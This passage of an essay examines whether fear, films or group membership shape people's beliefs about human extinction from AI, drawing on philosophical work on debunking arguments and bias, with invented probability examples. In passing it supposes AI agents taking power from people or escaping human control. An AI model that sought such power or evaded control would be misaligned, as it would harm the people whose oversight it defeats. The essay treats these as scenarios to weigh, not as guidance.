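Levy wrote in 2024 that it was probably too soon to judge whether AI experts who predict catastrophe were true believers responding to good evidence. Several have since given up their jobs. Coxon, who had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, quit at 27. The New Statesman reported that Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Hinton had already left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. The Spectator (2025) describes people who consider extinction so likely that they see no point in having children or planning far ahead.

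These people appear to mean what they say, so it is hard to dismiss them as an audience enjoying a story. They also gave up positions in the industry that supposedly profits from the warnings, which is evidence against the simplest commercial explanation, at least in their case. How much they sacrificed varied. Hinton was in his seventies and already famous, and Coxon gained an audience of millions, which anyone who suspects audience capture will regard as a reward.

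The beliefs of people who stay are harder to judge. Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon but still works for Anthropic. He may think he can reduce the danger from inside, in which case staying is consistent with believing in it. The same belief can lead one researcher to resign and another to stay, so a career decision is weak evidence of what someone believes unless we know what they expect it to achieve.

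Sincerity is also only half of Levy's test. A Millerite who gave away his farm was sincere but wrong, so the researchers' evidence matters more than their sacrifices. Bengio knew the story for years before ChatGPT and GPT-4 convinced him. If the story were irresistible, it should have convinced him sooner.

Hamiel suggests that Hubinger's estimate is unsurprising because Hubinger used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded. Colleagues there may have influenced him, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to apply to work there.

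Expert support for the warnings is wider than it was for Ehrlich's predictions but much narrower than it is for climate change. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by AI Impacts, the median estimate was a 5 percent chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Hamiel objects to combining the two outcomes because people can lose power without dying. The objection is fair, and the figure for extinction alone may be lower. Still, many experts who take the danger seriously have never belonged to a small group with a shared prophecy.

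### The Skynet problem

Films could also distort how much people worry about AI, even if they don't create the belief that it is dangerous. In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) apply the sociologist Max Weber's concept of "charisma" to threats. Weber used the word for a quality that makes people treat someone as having extraordinary powers. Agar and Vilaça's main example is Skynet, the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films.

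Conservationists have a similar problem, because people care a great deal about the Siberian tiger and very little about the sandy blind mole-rat, which is also endangered. Agar and Vilaça combine this with the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry". If the pool is fixed, extra worry about Skynet leaves less for less exciting threats, such as climate change or the next pandemic.

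Agar and Vilaça distinguish two kinds of cause for growing worry about a threat. An intrinsic cause is new evidence about the threat, and an extrinsic cause is anything else, such as a good film. After the television series *The Last of Us* showed a fungus wiping out most of humanity, viewers asked whether it could happen. The series gave them no evidence that it could, so it was an extrinsic cause. A paper showing that such fungi had begun to infect mice would be an intrinsic one. Agar and Vilaça accept that ChatGPT was an intrinsic reason to worry somewhat more about AI, and suggest that films account for part of the increase in worry since.

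They don't try to measure that part, and they don't estimate how likely extinction by AI is, so they can't show that people worry about it too much. A threat can be both charismatic and serious, like cancer, which is their own example of a charismatic disease. Tigers are charismatic too, and they really are endangered. The public also doesn't seem especially captivated by Skynet. Germans rated AI destroying humanity as a smaller personal risk than criminals using AI, and people in five countries ranked AI below war and climate change.

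People's capacity for worry may not be fixed either. In the Zurich experiments, headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about present harms. Those experiments measured immediate reactions, though, and a government's time and budget are more obviously limited than a reader's capacity for concern. Films can also have the opposite effect from the one Agar and Vilaça describe, since some people dismiss extinction by AI because it sounds like a film.

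### Different people, different causes

The fear explanation and the opposite explanation can both be right, because they may apply to different people, or to the same person at different times. An engineer who is proud of her work may avoid articles on the dangers of AI because she dreads what she would find. A lonely student may move to a new city, make friends who all expect the end within ten years, and come to expect it too. In Guingrich and Graziano's 2023 survey, lonelier and more neurotic people took a darker view of AI, but that doesn't make the engineer's case less plausible.

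But a writer who attributes Ruth's calm to buried fear and her neighbour's alarm to open fear has the same problem as A. Nobody, because no response could count against the theory. It therefore can't predict what a third neighbour will say when she hears the news.

Critics could avoid this by saying in advance whom they expect to believe in doom. If science fiction is responsible, people who have watched many films about killer machines should give higher estimates of the risk than others before they hear any argument, which a questionnaire could test. If group membership is responsible, newcomers' estimates should start out ordinary, rise after they join even when nothing has happened in AI, and fall again among those who leave. Researchers would have to ask people for their estimates before they joined, because a survey of current members can't separate those whom the group persuaded from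 those who came because they were already worried.

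## What follows about AI risk if a belief was shaped by fear

If researchers proved that Ruth disbelieves in human extinction from AI only because the prospect frightens her, AI would be just as dangerous as before, because the danger depends on what AI systems can do and whether people can control them. But if Ruth, or someone who trusts her, had counted her disbelief as a reason to think the danger is small, the discovery could weaken that reason.

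### Causes and reasons

Rejecting a claim only because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the example of Karl Marx, who may have had a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Some have suggested that the disease led to his views on alienation. Kahane argues that even if it did, a critic still has to find flaws in the reasons Marx gave for those views.

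In a 1941 essay, C. S. Lewis coined the term "Bulverism" for a common form of this mistake, in which someone assumes that an opponent is wrong and then explains the error. *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) retells his story of Ezekiel Bulver, an imaginary boy who hears his father insist that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies, "Oh, you say that because you are a man," and Bulver realizes that "refutation is no necessary part of argument".

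*Bulverism* (2010), a blog post about the essay, describes another of Lewis's examples, in which he imagines claiming to have a large sum of money. Anyone who doubts the claim should check the arithmetic rather than examine his state of mind. If the arithmetic is wrong, his psychology may help explain the mistake, but it can't show that he made one.

Sigmund Freud made a similar distinction in *The Future of an Illusion* (1927), which traces religious belief to the wish for a protective father. He called a belief an illusion if a wish played a large part in producing it, whether or not it was true. For example, a girl of modest means may believe that a prince will marry her, and in a few cases this has happened. Aristotle's belief that vermin develop out of dung was an error but not an illusion, because nobody wished it to be true. In Freud's sense, Ruth's belief that humanity will survive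 AI could be both an illusion and correct.

### How a debunking argument works

The cause of a belief can still matter. If Ruth had decided what to think about AI by flipping a coin, she would have no justification for her view, and she should give it up once somebody reminded her of the coin. A debunking argument tries to show that a belief has a similar problem. Kahane sets it out with two premises, which for Ruth would be:

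1. Dread explains why she disbelieves in extinction by AI.
2. Dread would have made her disbelieve whether or not AI was dangerous.

If both are true, her disbelief is unjustified.

The explanation has to rule out any role for the evidence, which makes it hard to establish. Every belief has some causes that have nothing to do with its truth. Kahane points out that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that doesn't count against relativity. Other causes are also good reasons for the belief, as in an example from White's *You just believe that because* (2010), where he thinks a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby is called Owen.

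Ruth's fear might also have led her to a good reason. She may have started reading about AI for reassurance and then found a sound argument that she would now accept even if she were calm. Kahane calls this post hoc justification. It would be post hoc rationalization if fear had also made a weak argument look sound. The two can be very hard to tell apart from outside, because in both cases a frightened person gives an argument for the comfortable conclusion.

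Even a successful debunking argument is, in Kahane's words, "purely negative". It can show that Ruth has no good reason for thinking extinction unlikely, but not that extinction is likely. A similar argument could apply to her neighbour, who expects extinction because he is anxious. Neither would then have a justified belief, though one of them might be right.

### When evidence of influence should change someone's mind

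In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for his graduate studies. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation mostly accepted a distinction in the philosophy of language that Harvard students mostly rejected, though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted it, and was disturbed that he probably did so because he had gone to Oxford.

Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, uses a simpler case to explain when such a discovery should worry people. You watch a video, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients, and leave convinced that it works. Then the experimenters tell you that hidden images in the video primed half of the participants to misread the data, and that they don't know which half you were in. You should now be less confident about pet therapy. You can't reason that pet therapy works and that you were therefore in the other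 half, because that assumes what is in doubt.

The experimenter could have been primed too, in the sense that anyone could. But she has no particular reason to think she was, so she can keep believing what the data support. Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief in question or on the arguments for it.

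By this rule, Ruth can ignore someone who merely says that fear might be affecting her judgement, but she should be less confident if an experiment shows that fear lowered the estimates of half the people in her position. She couldn't then defend her estimate by saying that AI is harmless and so fear led her to the truth.

White resisted making too much of such discoveries. He argued that Cohen's real problem was that equally able people had considered the same question and disagreed with him. Vavova replied that influence can be worrying even when nobody disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed a whole country into agreeing with him, their agreement would give them no reason to trust their beliefs.

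White and Vavova both reject a much stricter rule, which would require people to show independently that they are reliable before keeping a belief. Nobody could meet that standard for everything they believe, since any evidence they offered would rely on their own judgement. So neither a sceptic about extinction nor a believer has to prove that she is unafraid before she is entitled to her opinion.

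### Judging other people biased

Believing that AI is plainly dangerous doesn't justify concluding that an engineer who disagrees must be in denial, on the grounds that he is too clever and well informed to have missed the danger. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, calls this reasoning the dogmatic dismissal strategy. It fails because anyone could use it against every opponent, including people who know far more than they do.

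The evidence about human extinction from AI leaves room for disagreement, which makes it less fair to accuse someone of motivated disbelief. Ballantyne gives a clearer case: members of the Flat Earth Society who have seen the photographs from space and still deny that the Earth is round. Something other than evidence is probably keeping them from the right conclusion.

A better approach is to identify something that tends to bias people and show that it applies to this person. For example, if a man at a school music contest says that Aksel played better than Kirsten, and you then learn that he is Aksel's father, you can reasonably give his opinion less weight without assuming that Kirsten was better. But Ballantyne adds that the father might also be a professional judge who has trained himself not to favour his own pupils. So anyone who attributes bias to him should also look for things that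 could have corrected it, which people seldom do for an opponent.

People are also much better at noticing bias in others than in themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. Ballantyne attributes this partly to people judging others by their behavior but themselves by introspection, which usually doesn't reveal bias. Someone who remembers trying hard to be fair may conclude that she was. Even when researchers let people read or hear what others had been thinking, they still rated the others as more biased than themselves. Vanity also contributes to the blind spot. In a 1977 study, 94 percent of college teachers said their work was above average.

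Ballantyne compares a person in this position to a pilot flying a small plane above 10,000 feet. Lack of oxygen can make her reasoning unreliable while it still feels clear to her. She needs an oxygen detector to know whether she can trust her fuel calculation, because any recheck would rely on the same possibly impaired reasoning.

Feeling calm and objective gives a campaigner little reason to conclude that the sceptics are the frightened ones. If he says that talk of extinction frightens everybody, he also gives a reason to distrust his own judgement. On the same problem in the climate debate, *Debunking the Climate Sceptic and the Threat of Self‐Defeat* (2026) considers whether someone who dismisses climate sceptics as politically biased must doubt her own beliefs too, since politics may have influenced both sides. It argues that she need not, partly because a statistical tendency in a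 group doesn't show that a particular member is biased, and partly because evidence of bias is not always evidence of error. Both points defend the sceptic about AI risk as much as the believer.

The two sides need not be equally biased. *Bias defended*, a reply to several critics, argues that an unbiased believer is generally better placed than a biased one to keep her view when others disagree. But it is hard for a believer to know whether she is biased.

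### How much a frightened sceptic's opinion is worth

We can work out how much a motive should reduce the weight of someone's opinion. Suppose Ruth's friend Daniel has no view about AI and asks an engineer, who tells him that she doesn't believe in extinction. To keep things simple, the risk is either low or high. Daniel thinks that an engineer like her would have an 80 percent chance of disbelieving if the risk were low and a 30 percent chance if it were high. Her disbelief therefore favours low risk by 0.8 to 0.3, or about 2.7 to 1. If he started from even odds, he should now be 73 percent confident that the risk is low:

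0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) = 73 percent

Then Daniel learns that half of such engineers would disbelieve whatever the evidence, because the prospect frightens them. The other half respond to the evidence as before. He can't tell which half this engineer belongs to, so the chance that she would disbelieve becomes:

- if the risk is low: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90
- if the risk is high: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65

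Her disbelief now favours low risk by only 0.90 to 0.65, or about 1.4 to 1, and Daniel's confidence drops to 58 percent. The table shows what happens with other proportions:

| Share who would disbelieve regardless | How strongly disbelief favours low risk | Daniel's confidence in low risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| A quarter | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| Half | 1.4 to 1 | 58% |
| Three quarters | 1.2 to 1 | 54% |
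| Everyone | 1 to 1 | 50% |

Daniel started at 50 percent and never ends up below it, however common the motive is. An engineer who would disbelieve regardless is like a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees. Once Daniel knows it is stuck, he should ignore the reading, but he has no reason to think the room is freezing.

If Daniel had been 90 percent confident that the risk was low before he met the engineer, instead of 50 percent, her opinion would have raised that to 96 percent, and learning about her motive would then lower it to 93. Campaigners who expose her motive can remove the support her opinion gave, but they would need evidence about AI to move Daniel below 90 percent.

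The calculation assumes that fear produces the same amount of denial whether the risk is low or high. Suppose instead that fear would make 30 percent of engineers disbelieve whatever the evidence if the risk were low, and 80 percent if it were high. The probability of the engineer's disbelief would then be 0.86 in both cases, and Daniel could learn nothing about the risk from it. If the gap between the two percentages were any larger, her disbelief would be a sign of danger. But the thought of extinction is about as dreadful whether its true probability is high or low. Someone who treats denial as a sign of danger has to show that fear leads more people to deny the risk when it is high.

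Several sceptics together can still be strong evidence that the risk is low, even if fear may have shaped each one's opinion. If five engineers' opinions each favour low risk by 1.4 to 1, together they favour it by about 5 to 1, which would move Daniel from even odds to 84 percent confidence that the risk is low. This calculation assumes the engineers formed their opinions independently, and engineers who read the same papers and work for the same companies probably didn't.

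### People who believe despite the motive

Suppose Daniel asks another engineer who does believe in extinction by AI. An engineer with no motive to disbelieve would have a 70 percent chance of believing if the risk were high and a 20 percent chance if it were low, so his belief would favour high risk by 3.5 to 1. If half of all engineers would disbelieve regardless of the risk, those chances fall to 35 and 10 percent, but the ratio is still 3.5 to 1. The motive therefore makes believers rarer but doesn't weaken the evidence their belief provides.

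That is one reason to take Bengio's change of mind seriously, since he says that he would like to be convinced there is no need to worry. But in the model nobody has a motive to believe, and in life some people do. Suppose that one engineer in ten would believe in extinction regardless, perhaps because all his friends do, while half would still disbelieve regardless. Only 40 percent now respond to the evidence:

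- chance of believing if the risk is high: 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.38
- chance of believing if the risk is low: 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.18

An engineer's belief now favours high risk by only 2.1 to 1. If Daniel starts from even odds, he should be 68 percent confident that the risk is high, down from 78. One committed believer in ten makes this much difference because there are few other believers. If the risk is low, more than half of those who believe in extinction would have believed in it anyway.

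All of these numbers are invented, and nobody has measured what share of sceptics or believers would hold their view whatever the evidence. People are also rarely immune to evidence altogether. Fear may only make an engineer slower to change her mind, in which case her opinion is stronger evidence about AI risk than it would be if nothing could change it.

### Arguments still need answers

So far the engineer has given Daniel only her opinion, and he has to rely on her judgement. If she also gives him an argument, he can examine it for himself. She might say that AI agents lose track of long tasks, so they couldn't carry out a plan to take power from people. Daniel can find out how long a task current agents can complete, and ask whether several agents could divide up a longer one. The answers don't depend on whether she first thought of the argument while looking for comfort.

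Hinton's old reason for not worrying about AI was that neural networks were too primitive. This was a good reason twenty or thirty years ago, but it stopped being one when the networks improved. Nobody needed to discover a hidden motive to refute it, and discovering one at the time would not have changed how primitive the networks were.

Knowing the engineer's motive can still help Daniel decide what to check. Like Kunda's student with her exam results, a frightened engineer may say only true things but leave out the facts that worry her. So he should ask what she has left out and read someone who disagrees with her. He should do the same with a campaigner whose income or friendships depend on belief in the danger.

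Sometimes Daniel won't be able to follow an argument, for example if it relies on a mathematical result about how AI systems learn. If he takes the engineer's word that the result is sound, her possible motives matter again. He would do better to ask other people who understand the mathematics and have different motives.

### What fear-driven disbelief would predict

To be more than Bulverism (explaining why someone is wrong without first showing that they are), the fear explanation has to predict something that ordinary doubt doesn't. Ordinary doubters, for this purpose, are people who find the evidence for extinction weak and would find it just as weak if extinction didn't frighten them.

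| What changes | If fear drives the disbelief | If it is ordinary doubt |
|---|---|---|
| How much the prospect first frightened the person | More frightened people disbelieve more | More frightened people don't disbelieve more |
| How clear the evidence is | Ambiguous evidence lets estimates of the danger fall | Ambiguous evidence leaves estimates about where they were |
| Whether anyone offers a remedy | People disbelieve more when there is none | A remedy makes no difference to how dangerous AI seems if nobody acts |
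| Whether something unrelated to AI relieves the fear | Disbelief decreases | Disbelief stays the same |

The first comparison uses people's initial fear because, as in the nuclear surveys, someone who has denied a danger may already feel calm.

In experiments by Engelmann and colleagues, people's answers about flashed patterns leaned further toward comfort when the patterns were harder to see, which makes the experiments a good model for the prediction about ambiguity. Levy similarly argues that bias in general is decisive only when the evidence is fairly evenly balanced, and that even then people usually come round in time. On that view, both frightened sceptics and ordinary doubters should change their minds as the evidence gets clearer. To tell the two apart, researchers have to look at which way people lean while the evidence is still unclear.

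The prediction about remedies comes from research on fear appeals, which suggests that people who see no way to control a danger may control their fear instead. A remedy that people dislike can have the opposite effect, so researchers should test several remedies.

Relieving the fear is the most useful of these tests because it also distinguishes fear that lowers people's estimates of extinction from fear that raises them. Suppose an anxiety treatment unrelated to AI leaves people much calmer. Their estimates should then rise if fear had been lowering them, fall if fear had been raising them, and hardly change if people had simply been weighing the evidence. The relief must not come from good news about AI, such as a new safety law, because that would be a reason to lower the estimate. The test may miss people whose denial has already removed their fear, since they have little left to relieve.

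People can also disagree because they start from different assumptions, like the two neighbours who heard the same climate warning. Davies, in *Science Communication, Cultural Cognition and the Pull of Epistemic Paternalism*, treats this as a rival explanation to motivated reasoning. One way to tell the two apart in the case of AI is to ask about a pleasant prospect that relies on the same assumption. If Ruth doubts that AI will outperform human scientists within ten years, she should be as doubtful of a promise that it will cure most diseases as of a warning that it will escape control. If she accepts the promise but rejects the warning because, she says, machines will never be that clever, her assumption about AI can't explain the difference. She may have another reason, such as confidence that people will keep control, and it would be fair to ask for it before blaming fear.

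### Checking one's own view

Ruth can't run an experiment on herself, but she can adapt these tests. She could write down how likely she thinks AI is to cause human extinction within a given period if nobody acts to prevent it, along with her main reasons and what would change her mind. Without a written record, she could easily misremember her old estimate as close to her current one.

She could then make the estimate again on several days when nothing has happened in AI but her mood is different. Hinton noticed his own outlook changing with his mood. If her estimate is usually 1 percent when the subject is upsetting her and 4 percent when she is calm, fear may be pushing it down. She should treat this as a hint, because estimates from a few days could differ by chance and knowing what she is testing could influence them.

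Another check is to imagine that the same evidence concerns a distant planet whose inhabitants are building AI. Ruth has no pupils there and nothing to lose. If she thinks the inhabitants have a 10 percent chance of destroying themselves but puts humanity's chance at one in a million, she should be able to say what makes humanity safer. A reader convinced of doom can use the same check, and he may find that he gives the strangers much better odds of survival than he gives humanity.

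Psychologists often advise people to consider the opposite of what they believe. Ballantyne warns that this can backfire, because people who try harder may become more convinced that they were right. This may be because someone who struggles to think of a tenth objection concludes that few good ones exist. Ruth might do better to look for the two strongest objections to her view, or to ask someone who disagrees with her to choose what she reads. Ballantyne also suggests learning from officials who step aside when they have a personal interest in a decision. Ruth could similarly show a colleague her reasons without revealing her conclusion, and ask what estimate those reasons seem to support.

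If the checks suggest that fear has influenced Ruth's estimate, how much she should change it depends on what they found. Vavova points out that nobody can correct for an influence without knowing in which direction it shifted their belief. If Ruth has good reason to think that fear lowered her estimate, she should raise it. If she only knows that the subject upsets her, she should be less sure of her estimate without raising or lowering it. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes grey cases, in which an irrelevant influence gives someone a reason to investigate further but not to abandon the belief. Ruth's is probably a grey case, so her next step would be to read the summary she had been avoiding.

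Someone who lies awake worrying about AI can check whether fear is affecting his estimate of the risk of human extinction. If the estimate falls from 40 to 15 percent after a month of good sleep, with no news about AI in between, fear was probably keeping it high.
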